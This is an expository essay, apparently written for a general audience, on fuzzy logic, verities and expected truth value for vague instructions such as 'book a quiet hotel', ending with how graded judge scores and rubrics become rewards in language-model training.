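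In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith made a similar point about classes. Nothing should belong to the class of apples that are not apples, but under the minimum, anything that is an apple to degree 0.5 belongs to this class to degree 0.5. They also objected that a thing can fit a combined description better than it fits one of the parts. Paul Kay had already raised this problem, noting that a plant can be an excellent example of a pussy willow but a poor example of a willow. No t-norm allows the combined degree to be higher than the degree of either part.

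Defenders of fuzzy logic reply that this second objection confuses membership with typicality, since a pussy willow is a willow to degree 1, even if it is an untypical one. This answers the pussy willow example, but it is less clear that it answers the example of the metallic containers, most of which also scored higher on the combined description than on one of its parts. The reply would apply there too if the students were rating typicality.

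### Two kinds of "and"

Nicholas Smith, the philosopher who proposed Closeness, thinks critics have refuted only a small part of fuzzy logic. Many assume that "and" must mean the minimum. Łukasiewicz's logic has a weak "and", which takes the minimum, and a strong "and", which follows the Łukasiewicz rule. The strong one gives 0 for "red and orange". It also gives 0 for every contradiction, because the degrees of a statement and its negation always add to 1.

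This gives Kamp the result he wanted without abandoning truth-functionality. But the strong "and" also gives 0 for "red and red" and for "red and small", so a speaker has to switch to the weak one for those. The reply therefore produces the right numbers only if she chooses between the two using something she can't learn from the degrees, namely that red excludes orange but not small.

A better reply is that a theory of degrees has two separable parts. One gives degrees to simple statements such as "the patch is red", and the other calculates the degrees of compound statements from them. Osherson and Edward Smith assumed that anyone who accepts the first part will want a truth-functional rule for the second. But a theorist can keep the degrees of simple statements and evaluate compound ones in another way, such as by considering all the admissible ways of making the words precise. Fine's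 argument, if it succeeds, is therefore an argument against truth-functional rules and not against degrees, so an agent could accept it and still believe that Alder is quiet to degree 0.9.

Nicholas Smith also points out how much the objection relies on intuition. Fine writes that a contradiction is "surely" false even when its parts are indefinite, and others simply assert it. Several critics mention that some people have different intuitions but carry on as if this didn't matter, though it is possible to ask people about their intuitions.

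### Five men in a police line-up

In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 undergraduates at Simon Fraser University a picture of five men in a police line-up. The men appeared to be 5′4″, 5′7″, 5′11″, 6′2″ and 6′6″ tall, and they didn't stand in order of height. The students answered "true", "false" or "can't tell" to four statements about each man. Each student received all twenty statements in a different random order. The 5′11″ man was the clearest borderline case.

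| Statement about the man of 5′11″ | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted the contradiction than rejected it for the 5′11″ man, and they accepted it less often for the other men. This counts against Kamp's version of the objection, which takes it to be obvious that "tall and not tall" is entirely false of a borderline man.

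The minimum gives a contradiction degree 0 for clear cases and up to 0.5 in the middle, which resembles the result but doesn't fit its numbers. Only 25% of the students said it was true that the man was not tall. If the share of people who call a statement true is its degree of truth, no t-norm can give the contradiction more than 0.25, but 44.7% of the students accepted it. Alxatib and Pelletier also object that the comparison treats this share as a degree of truth in the first place.

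The answers of individual students are stronger evidence against t-norms. Of the 34 who accepted the contradiction, only one said both halves were true. Nineteen said one half was true and the other false, and eleven said both were false. No t-norm can make a conjunction true when both of its parts are false.

Alxatib and Pelletier explain this pattern with an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that hearers expect speakers to be informative. On their account, "tall" has a strong reading, true only of men who are tall under every way of making the word precise, and a weak reading, true of men who are tall under at least one. Hearers prefer the strong reading because it is more informative. The man of 5′11″ is then neither strongly tall nor strongly not tall, so a student can call both simple statements false. But on the strong reading "tall and not tall" would be true of nobody,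 so hearers use the weak reading, on which the phrase describes exactly the borderline men.

Ripley asked people how strongly they agreed that a circle was both near a square and not near it. Alxatib and Pelletier report that many chose 7, the strongest agreement on a seven-point scale, whereas a fuzzy theory would predict a moderate answer. Ripley calls his conclusions tentative. Égré has since modelled such answers by assuming that people perceive heights with random error and apply different standards to "tall" and "clearly tall".

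Nicholas Smith doubts that answers like these reveal much about meaning. A full understanding of "tall" need not determine what someone should say about "tall and not tall" in a borderline case. People asked to write various sentences in coloured ink might all choose the same colours, but this wouldn't show that the colours were part of what the words mean. The warning is fair, but the same doubt applies to the critics' intuition that a contradiction must have degree 0. Anyone who takes degrees from surveys and gives this reply would also have to explain why people's answers about "quiet" are good evidence and their answers about "quiet and near" are not.

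The experiment therefore weakens Kamp's argument but does not support the minimum rule. It does not affect Fine's comparison of "pink and red" with "pink and small", because the students judged only height.

### Edgington's verities

Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*, keeps degrees of truth but gives up truth-functionality. Decock and Douven (2017) explain that her degrees, which she calls verities, measure how close a statement is to being clearly true, and that they obey the rules of probability, though they are not chances.

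In probability theory, the value of "A and B" is the value of A multiplied by the value of B given A. For verities, we can take the value of "B given A" to be the degree B would have if we decided that A was true. If we decide that the patch is red, "it is red" has degree 1 and "it is orange" has degree 0. So "red and red" gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and "red and orange" gets 0.5 × 0 = 0. If calling the patch red makes no difference to whether it is small, "red and small" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. All three results agree with what seemed right. The value of "red or orange" is the sum of their separate values minus the value of "red and orange", so it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1, as Fine wanted.

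Verities also offer a solution to the sorites paradox about childhood, again because tiny errors add up over many steps. Similarly, an author may be almost certain of each claim in her book and still be confident that at least one is wrong.

The drawback is that "there is a last day on which she is a child" is fully true, although the claim that any particular day is the last one is almost entirely false. Supervaluationists have the same problem, because every way of making "child" precise gives her a last day as a child. A defender can treat the version of the paradox with a separate premise for each day as the basic one, but still has to explain why the general premise sounds true.

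Decock and Douven complain that Edgington doesn't explain what verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. Their answer builds on Kamp and Partee's proportions of sharpenings, which automatically obey the rules of probability. If the patch is red on half the sharpenings and orange on the other half, it is both on none of them. Decock and Douven argue that the proportions reflect how our concepts are related, which is information that a truth-functional rule leaves out.

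It is less clear how verities relate to truth. Edgington suggests that her theory and the classical one, on which every statement is either true or false, are compatible descriptions of the same thing. She also denies that verities are new truth values. Jones rejects the first suggestion in *Verities and truth-values*, arguing that classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two theories fit together. One possible difficulty with combining them is that "this room is quiet" would have almost the same verity for two rooms just either side of a sharp boundary for "quiet", but would be true of one and false of the other.

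Edgington denies that verities are truth values. Jones replies by distinguishing two uses of the notion of truth. One belongs to a theory of meaning, which explains how the parts of a sentence contribute to the whole. The other only helps us express agreement, as when we say "everything she told you is true" instead of repeating it all. Jones thinks Edgington's arguments concern the second use, so verities may still be truth values in the first sense. If he is right, a verity can serve as a degree of satisfaction. An agent could still choose the hotel for which "it is quiet and near" is closest to being clearly true even if he is wrong.

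### What 0.9 and 0.5 leave open

Suppose there are a hundred equally weighted ways of making both "quiet" and "near" precise, and Alder is quiet on 90 of them and near on 50. It can't be both on more than 50. Since it fails to be quiet on only 10, it must be quiet on at least 40 of the 50 on which it is near. So Alder's degree for "quiet and near" is between 0.4 and 0.5. The same calculation gives a range for the other hotels.

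| Hotel | Quiet | Near | Lowest possible | If unconnected | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Birch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Cedar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last three columns are the results of the Łukasiewicz rule, the product and the minimum. The minimum is therefore correct if a single level of strictness governs both words, so that the strictest standard for noise always goes with the strictest standard for distance. The product is correct if the two standards vary independently. The Łukasiewicz rule is correct here if being strict about one word always goes with being lenient about the other. Birch beats Alder under the minimum and loses under the other two rules.

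This also helps to explain why Alder and Cedar tie under the minimum, although Alder is quieter and no farther from the station. Alder is quiet by any standard that counts Cedar as quiet, so Cedar can never have a higher combined degree than Alder. They tie only if Cedar is quiet on every sharpening on which a 700 m walk counts as near. If even a few sharpenings count the walk as near and Alder's 33 dB as quiet but Cedar's 45 dB as too loud, Alder has the higher degree. An agent that doesn't know the connection can safely prefer Alder to Cedar, but not Alder to Birch.

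The connection in question is between the standards for "quiet" and "near", not between facts about hotels. In most towns, hotels near the station are noisier. This affects which hotels are available, but not the degree to which a particular hotel is both quiet and near. An agent that estimated the connection from a list of hotels would measure how noise varies with location instead of how the standards are connected.

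The agent could instead ask people directly how far "quiet and near" applies to Alder. This needs no rule, but the agent would have to ask again for every new combination of noise and distance. The answers may also break the rules of probability. In the line-up experiment, a much larger share of students accepted "tall and not tall" than accepted "not tall", but the verity of a conjunction cannot be higher than the verity of either part.

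### "Brief and concise"

Some instructions contain conditions that largely repeat each other, as "quiet" and "peaceful" did for the traveller. Suppose an editor asks for a "brief and concise" summary, meaning the same thing by both words, and a draft satisfies each to degree 0.7. Multiplying the degrees gives 0.49, so an agent that used the product and required at least 0.6 would reject the draft only because the editor repeated the condition.

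Repetition can also change which draft wins. Suppose she asks for a summary that is "brief, concise and accurate". One draft satisfies these conditions to degrees 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and another to degrees 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The first has the higher product, by 0.486 to 0.441. If we drop "concise" as a repetition, the second has the higher product, by 0.63 to 0.54. The ranking by mean also reverses. The editor may have wanted to emphasize brevity by saying it twice, but it would be safer to ask her than to infer it from her wording.

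In fact "brief" and "concise" are not exact synonyms, since a two-line note can contain a wasted line and a long contract can contain no wasted words. An agent can use verities to represent this partial overlap. If counting this section's first draft as brief would raise its verity for "concise" from 0.7 to 0.9, the draft is both brief and concise to degree 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. None of the four rules gives this number, because it depends on how far the two words overlap.

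### "Brief and thorough"

Other conditions conflict with each other. Suppose a client asks for a report that is "brief and thorough". The degree of "brief" falls linearly from 1 at 2 pages to 0 at 12, and the degree of "thorough" rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the same range, so the two degrees always add up to 1.

| Length | Brief | Thorough | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
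| 4 pages | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 pages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 pages | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |

The minimum and the product favour 7 pages, while the other two rules give the agent no reason to prefer any length. A reader may reasonably call a seven-page report both brief and thorough, so its combined degree should be above 0. The zeros would be correct if "thorough" meant only "not brief". In that case, the client would be asking for something like a patch that is both red and orange, and the agent should tell her so.

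Brevity and thoroughness conflict mostly because writing is difficult, and a good writer can reduce the conflict. She might cut repetition to produce a five-page report that is brief to degree 0.7 and thorough to degree 0.6. However the two words are connected, this report is both brief and thorough to at least degree 0.3. A painter can't reduce the conflict between red and orange, because making a patch redder always makes it less orange.

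Sometimes people even ask for a contradiction. A traveller might want a hotel that is "near the station and not near it", meaning a short distance away. With verities, every hotel satisfies this to degree 0, so an agent that maximized them would have no reason to prefer one hotel to another. Under the minimum, the best hotel is 700 m away, where both halves have degree 0.5. On Alxatib and Pelletier's account, the traveller is describing a borderline distance, and this hotel is what she asked for. An agent that used the minimum would therefore choose the right hotel, but it would not book the room if it required a degree of at least 0.6.

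## Partial satisfaction compared with a chance of full satisfaction

In most of the examples so far, the agent knew how loud each room was, and the only difficulty was that "quiet" is vague. Now suppose it has to choose between two hotels and doesn't know how loud one of them is. The Willow's rooms are at 39 dB, so they are quiet to degree 0.7. The Poplar is the hotel beside the nightclub, and there is a 70% chance that the nightclub has closed. Booking the Willow is certain to satisfy "book a quiet hotel" to degree 0.7. Booking the Poplar has a 70% chance of satisfying it fully and a 30% chance of failing completely.

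### Averaging over situations

A degree of truth is not a probability, but the agent needs some way to weigh one against the other. One proposal is to rank actions by expected truth value, the average degree of truth of a statement over the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. Williams (2010), in *Supposition and desire in a non-classical setting*, writes it as

*b*(*q*) = Σ *c*(*w*)|*q*|*w*

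Here *c*(*w*) is the probability the agent gives to situation *w*, and the single symbol |*q*|*w* stands for the degree of truth of the statement *q* in that situation. If every degree is 0 or 1, *b*(*q*) is the probability that *q* is true.

"The Willow is quiet" has degree 0.7 in every situation, so its average is 0.7. The Poplar's average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The formula also covers mixtures of vagueness and uncertainty. If the Aspen puts half its guests in rooms at 33 dB and half in rooms at 45 dB, and the agent can't choose which, the average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so all three hotels tie.

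The tie disappears if the degrees are relabelled in a way that keeps their order:

| Hotel | Possible degrees of "quiet" | Average | Average of the squares | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow | 0.7 for certain | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Aspen | 0.9 or 0.5, equally likely | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Poplar | 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Squaring the degrees ranks the Poplar first, and taking their square roots ranks it last. The Poplar's average stays the same either way, because 0 and 1 are their own squares and square roots. When the agent knew the sound levels and had only one condition to meet, relabelling the degrees made no difference to the choice. Here there is still only one condition, but the agent doesn't know the sound levels, so uncertainty alone is enough to make the distances between degrees matter.

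Averaging assumes that a room that is quiet to degree 0.7 lies exactly 70% of the way from a room that isn't quiet at all to one that is fully quiet. The same room gets 0.82 on Hampton's S-shaped curve, and the Willow then beats the Poplar.

### Fido

Nicholas Smith has a general reason for using the average, since he holds that a person's degree of belief in a statement is its expected truth value. As Keefe (2016) explains in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, degrees of belief on this view behave like probabilities when nothing is vague, and equal degrees of truth when the facts are known and only the word is vague. When the person is unsure of the facts and the word is also vague, the expected truth value combines probabilities with degrees of truth.

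Smith argues for a single kind of belief on the grounds that believing something to a degree is having a tendency of a certain strength to act as if it were true. Someone may be unsure about "Fido is dangerous" both because "dangerous" is vague and because she doesn't know the dog. But when Fido barks, she will do one particular thing, and she can't back away slowly and run off screaming at the same time. Smith concludes that her tendency to act as if Fido is dangerous has only one strength, whatever the sources of her uncertainty.

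Keefe replies that a single action doesn't require a single tendency behind it. Tendencies don't always lead to action, and one tendency is compatible with many different actions. Even if Smith is right that everything that bears on Fido combines into one strength, that strength need not be the average. Partial truth could count for less than an equal chance of full truth. The dog's owner has to act too, but that doesn't determine how she should weigh partial truth against a chance of full truth.

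Keefe's main objection is that the probabilities in the formula come from the believer but the degrees of truth come from the world. Suppose Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, and Tek is a borderline case of "tall". Bob applies the word more readily than Cam, so it would be natural to say he believes "Tek is tall" to a higher degree. On Smith's account, both must believe it to exactly the degree to which it is true. Keefe considers the reply that the ordinary theory of probability also relies on objective truth values. She answers that the ordinary theory still lets believers differ in the probabilities they give to situations, whereas in Tek's case there is no uncertainty to differ about.

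She suggests that a better formula would use how true the believer judges the statement to be. An agent that uses a membership function already does something like this, since the function is its own estimate of how people use "quiet". Her objection is therefore more serious for Smith's account of belief than for an agent that uses his formula, though the agent still has to justify averaging its estimates.

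### A bet that pays 70 pence

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. In the ordinary theory, people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability are open to one. J. B. Paris extended this result to partly true statements in 2001. As Williams reports it, a person is open to a Dutch book exactly when her degrees of belief are not expected truth values.

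De Finetti's bets, whose fair price measures a person's degree of belief, pay everything or nothing. Paris needs a rule for statements that are only partly true, and his bets pay in proportion to truth. At 39 dB, the Willow is quiet to degree 0.7, so a one-pound bet on "the Willow is quiet" pays 70 pence. If a traveller knows the noise level but believes only to degree 0.5 that the Willow is quiet, she will sell the bet for 50 pence and is certain to pay out 70. If she believes it to degree 0.9, she will buy the bet for 90 pence and get 70 back.

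The argument also works when she doesn't know how loud the hotel is. Suppose she believes to degree 0.7 that it is quiet and to degree 0.5 that it isn't. She will pay £1.20 for the two bets together. The degrees of truth of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so the bets pay a total of £1 at any sound level, and she loses 20 pence.

All of this depends on how the bets pay. If a bookmaker paid the square of the degree, the Willow bet would pay 49 pence, and anyone who priced it at 70 pence would be certain to lose 21. If he paid a pound on any statement true to more than degree 0.5, the only safe price would be a pound. The bet on the Poplar would be worth 70 pence on average under all three schemes. The Dutch book argument therefore shows that prices should match average payouts, but not that a statement true to degree 0.7 should pay 70 pence.

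Anyone who agrees that the Willow bet should pay 70 pence has already agreed that certain satisfaction to degree 0.7 is worth a 70% chance of full satisfaction, which is what someone comparing the Willow with the Poplar needs to decide. Paris's result can't justify that payout. It does show a person who accepts the payout that her beliefs about many different statements must all be averages over one set of probabilities, which is far from obvious.

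Williams mentions a second argument, which adapts James Joyce's theorem about accuracy. Joyce showed that if a person's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, some other set of degrees of belief is closer to the truth in every possible situation. The version for partly true statements measures how close beliefs are to degrees of truth, so it also takes the distances between degrees for granted.

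### Schiffer's two kinds of partial belief

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer denies that the two figures of 0.7 measure the same attitude. He distinguishes standard partial belief, which ought to obey the rules of probability, from vagueness-related partial belief, which ought not to. Someone who believes to degree 0.5 that each of two separate coins will land heads should believe to degree 0.25 that both will. But if a hotel is borderline quiet and borderline near, someone who believes to degree 0.5 that it is quiet, and to the same degree that it is near, need not be less confident that it is both.

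Smith agrees that beliefs behave differently in the two cases, but he explains the difference with one kind of belief. On his theory, "quiet and near" is only as true as the less true of its two parts, and a person who knows the facts believes it to that degree. So the difference doesn't show which view is right.

If Schiffer is right, the agent is unsure about the Poplar and ambivalent about the Willow, and these attitudes aren't interchangeable even when their degrees are equal. But his distinction doesn't determine which hotel is better. Keefe notes that someone who separates the two kinds of belief may put few constraints on how they relate, so the agent would need a further rule to choose a hotel.

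*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) defends the separation with an example in which two rational people have the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief, yet decide differently. For a simple case of this sort, suppose one traveller has booked the Willow and another the Poplar, and each believes to degree 0.7 that her hotel is quiet. The Poplar traveller has a good reason to pay for a phone call to ask whether the nightclub has closed, since she could still change her booking. The Willow traveller already knows her hotel's sound level, so she would learn nothing by calling. Smith could reply that the travellers also differ in an ordinary belief, because only one of them is unsure about a nightclub. That seems right about this case, and it explains the different decisions without a second kind of belief, but it also means that 0.7 leaves out something the agent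 needs to know.

### The patch in the bag

A different challenge to averaging comes from a view that keeps the formula but rejects degrees of truth. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams (2011) considers philosophers who think that every statement is either true or false, but that in borderline cases it is indeterminate which. They accept that one way of making "red" precise is correct but, unlike epistemicists, they don't think that which one is correct is a hidden fact nobody knows.

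Suppose a bag contains a patch of paint that is equally likely to be clearly red or a borderline shade. If "red" applies to the borderline shade to degree 0.5, the expected truth value of "the patch is red" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. On the view Williams describes, the right degree of belief is 1 if the borderline shade counts as red and 0.5 if it doesn't, so 0.75 is definitely wrong, even though it is indeterminate which of the other two values is right.

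The difference affects what people should do. Someone who wants a red patch and believes to degree 1 that she has one won't exchange it for any gamble. If she believes it to degree 0.5, she will exchange it for any better than even chance of a clearly red patch. If she believes it to degree 0.75, she will exchange it only for a chance above 75%, and on this view that policy is a mistake however "red" should be interpreted.

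Williams connects this with a puzzle about a flooded mine. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. If they block the right shaft, everyone lives, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they do nothing, one miner drowns. With even odds, five miners drown on average if the rescuers block a shaft, so they should do nothing, even though that is not the best choice in either situation. Such a compromise can be right under ordinary uncertainty, but on the view that Williams describes, an option is definitely wrong under indeterminacy if it is second best on every way of making the words precise. Elson's rule excluded the Maple, which was fairly quiet on both measures, for the same reason.

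A degree theorist will see this as a reason to reject the view, since booking the Maple looks sensible. But it shows that not everyone must accept averaging in borderline cases, so an agent that averages has sided with one group of theories.

### What a night at 39 dB is worth

Suppose the traveller accepts expected truth value as the measure of how well a booking can be expected to satisfy her instruction. She may still prefer a different booking, because she cares about more than the instruction mentions. Williams extends a standard theory of desire, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, to cover partly true statements. Let *v*(*w*) be how much a person would like situation *w* to be the actual one. The desirability of a statement *p* is then

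*D*(*p*) = Σ *b*(*w*|*p*)*v*(*w*), where *b*(*w*|*p*) = *c*(*w*)|*p*|*w* / *b*(*p*)

The second formula describes how to suppose that *p* is true. The agent multiplies the probability of each situation by the degree to which *p* is true there, then divides by *b*(*p*) so that the results add up to 1. The multiplication reduces the probability of a situation to 0 if *p* is false there, and lowers it if *p* is only partly true.

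Suppose the traveller will stay at either the Hawthorn or the Linden, and each is equally likely until the agent books. The Hawthorn is quiet to degree 0.9, but its rooms are damp and a night there is worth 40 to her. The Linden is quiet to degree 0.6 and dry, and a night there is worth 70. Booking the Hawthorn satisfies "book a quiet hotel" to a higher degree than booking the Linden, 0.9 against 0.6, but it is less desirable, 40 against 70.

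Before the booking, the statement "her hotel is quiet" has an expected truth value of 0.75. Supposing it true raises the weight of the Hawthorn from 0.5 to 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 and lowers that of the Linden to 0.4, so the statement's desirability is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52. Without that supposition, the average is 55. Hearing that her hotel was quiet would therefore be slightly bad news, even though she asked for a quiet hotel. Williams also considers a stricter kind of supposition, which rules out every situation where the statement is less than fully true. Here that would rule out both hotels, so there would be no outcomes left to average.

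Perhaps the traveller cares only about quiet. Williams discusses people for whom the only good is the truth of a single statement, such as that a loved one has a happy life. He suggests that a situation in which the statement is true to degree 0.5 may then have desirability 0.5. His definition allows that value but doesn't require it, because it takes the values of situations as given. A traveller who sleeps almost as well at 39 dB as in silence might give the Willow 95 out of 100, while a musician who needs complete quiet for a recording might give it 0. If both give 100 to full quiet and 0 to a room beside an open nightclub, the Poplar is worth 70 to each of them. The traveller should then book the Willow and the musician the Poplar, though the degrees of truth are the same for both.

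The agent could find these values by asking each traveller for the lowest chance of a fully quiet room that she would accept in place of a guaranteed night at 39 dB. If the first traveller says 95%, the agent can use 0.95 for the Willow. That figure has a clear meaning in a choice between risks, and no one has shown that 0.7 does. But 0.95 measures how much she wants the room, not how true it is that the room is quiet.

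Adding up degrees raises the same problem as averaging them. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams imagines a bower bird that values an outcome by how many blue things it contains. The bird can peck right to create one blue object, or left to create two borderline ones. If each object counts by its degree of blueness, two objects that are blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2, and the bird should peck left. At degree 0.4 they add 0.8, and it should peck right. If only truly blue objects count, and borderline objects are neither truly blue nor truly not blue, pecking left adds nothing. If the degrees are squared before they are added, the bird should peck right even in the first case, since 0.36 + 0.36 is less than 1.

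### Alpha and the Cabinet

The stakes are higher when a person doesn't know whether she will be the one who benefits. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined a machine, the Cabinet, that changes people so drastically that it is indeterminate whether they survive. Alpha goes in and Omega comes out, and no fact settles whether Omega is Alpha. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) adds a broker who offers Alpha an investment the day before he enters. If Alpha gives up a small sum now, Omega will be rich. Otherwise, Alpha can spend the money on a last party. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself.

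Williams counts Alpha's life up to the Cabinet as −100, the years after it as +100, riches as +100 and the party as +10. The outcomes are then worth the following to Alpha:

| Choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet killed half the people who entered it, Alpha could use the ordinary method. Investing would be worth 0 on average and rejecting −40, so he should invest. An agent that weights values by degrees of truth gets the same figures for the original Cabinet if "Omega is Alpha" is true to degree 0.5. In general, if it is true to degree *d*, investing is worth 200*d* − 100 and rejecting is worth 100*d* − 90, so investing is better whenever *d* is greater than 0.1.

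Williams describes four ways people might respond if the offer were repeated with larger or smaller prizes, perhaps with their memory wiped each time. Some would always invest, and some never would. Others would invest only if the prize was above a certain size. The last group would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse, even when the prize was the same.

Averaging leads to the threshold pattern. With *d* at 0.5, Alpha should invest if the riches are worth more than 20 to him. Williams thinks that the best support for this pattern, apart from the epistemicist's appeal to ordinary ignorance, is a theory on which truth comes in degrees. He follows the philosopher David Lewis here. In a debate with Derek Parfit about what matters in survival, Lewis argued that indeterminate identity lets a person care about both identity and psychological connectedness without the two diverging. Williams (2014)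 examines this debate in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*.

He rules out the first two patterns by assuming that Alpha should care about Omega's future, for selfish reasons, if and only if Omega is Alpha. If Alpha should always ignore Omega's gains in such a case, it follows that Omega isn't Alpha, and if Alpha should always count them in full, it follows that Omega is Alpha. Both conclusions contradict the claim that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha.

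The threshold and inconstant patterns remain, and Williams develops a theory to make sense of the inconstant one. Each way of settling whether Omega is Alpha makes one choice better. Alpha should choose at random, with a chance of investing equal to the proportion of these ways that make investing better. The degree of 0.5 is thus the chance that Alpha acts in a certain way, not a weight on the outcome's value. Williams means that the choice itself is random, not that Alpha decides to follow a random device such as a coin toss.

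| Value of the riches | Average for investing | Average for rejecting | Choice by averaging | Williams's random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −42.5 | −40 | Reject | Invests half the time |
| 30 | −35 | −40 | Invest | Invests half the time |
| 100 | 0 | −40 | Invest | Invests half the time |

The last column never changes because, for every prize in the table, investing is better if Omega is Alpha and worse if he isn't. This is a serious drawback if degrees of truth are available. A prize of 100 gives Alpha much more reason to invest than a prize of 15, yet he is no more likely to do so. Williams offers the theory to people who reject both epistemicism and degrees of truth, and who therefore have no weights to average with. He doesn't claim to have proved that people should be inconstant. He says his idea grew out of Schiffer's account of the ambivalence people feel about borderline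 cases, though Schiffer told him that this account should exclude inconstant behaviour.

Degree theorists don't have to average either. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams considers a rule on which a person should choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. For example, someone who has promised to bring the bower bird something blue should bring a blue spoon rather than a greenish-blue fork. If this rule applied to the Cabinet, Alpha should invest only if "Omega is Alpha" is true to more than degree 0.5, whereas under averaging he should invest above 0.1. At degree 0.3, investing averages −40 and rejecting averages −60, but rejecting is permissible to degree 0.7, so the rule favors rejecting. The rule depends only on which option is permissible to the higher degree, so it ignores how much Alpha stands to gain.

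The random rule also gives an answer for the hotels. Suppose the Willow counts as quiet on 70% of the acceptable ways of making "quiet" precise. On those, booking the Willow is certain to succeed, which is better than the Poplar's 70% chance of success. On the other 30%, booking the Willow is certain to fail, so the Poplar is better. The agent should therefore book the Willow with 70% probability and the Poplar with 30%, although the two are equally good under averaging. Two travellers who make the same request could then get different hotels, and nobody could give them a reason for the difference.

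Williams's later account in *Indeterminate Oughts* makes such choices more stable. On this account, someone who has to act on an indeterminate question makes a judgment about it and resolves to act the same way in similar cases. An agent that followed it would decide once whether 39 dB counts as quiet. Depending on that judgment, it would then always book the Willow or always book the Poplar for such travellers, though the opposite judgment would have been equally proper.

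## Turning graded judgments into training rewards

An agent that compares the Willow with the Poplar uses degrees to choose between existing hotels. Developers also use graded scores to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. They reward a model for answers that score well, so that it learns to write more answers like them.

### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For a chatbot, an attempt is an answer to a user's request, or prompt. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation,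 a measure of how spread out the scores are. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. After this adjustment they have 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training favours the best answer, discourages the worst and does neither to the other two. Doubling every score, or adding 0.1 to each, would not change these values. But squaring the scores gives 1.52, −0.12, −0.12 and −1.29, so training now slightly discourages the two middle answers as well. GRPO therefore depends on the distances between degrees, and human judgments are a much weaker basis for those distances than for the order of the degrees.

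If all four answers get the same score, every result is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Ties at full satisfaction were fine for a traveller who only wanted to sleep, but in training they make the judge's scores useless. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore recommends a reward that keeps partial credit and differs whenever answers differ in quality.

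A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem and give a reward of 1 or 0. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such tasks crisp, and contrast them with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. "Fuzzy" here doesn't mean "vague", since their examples of fuzzy tasks include identifying objects in images, which people often find easy. But vague criteria are one reason experts disagree.

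*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The candidate had applied a good-faith exception without naming the section of the law that contains it. All three examiners agreed that the conclusion was correct, but one treated the omission as decisive, while the other two took off only a few marks. Three language models gave the answer scores between these extremes. No program can check such an answer against a key, so developers who want to train a model on legal essays or medical advice need a judge that can give partial credit.

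### Advice on sodium bicarbonate

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the judge a separate rubric for each prompt. The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion. This is the weighted mean again, with every degree either 0 or 1. Gunjal and colleagues note that the formula also works with values in between. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers and were asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. They labelled each criterion as essential (weight 1), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). An answer earns the weight of a pitfall by avoiding it.

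One prompt describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The table gives a shortened version of the prompt's rubric and two hypothetical answers, a cautious one that explains everything but never states a dose and a brief one that states the right dose but leaves out some of the explanation.

| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Brief answer |
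|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial dose | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Interprets the blood result | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
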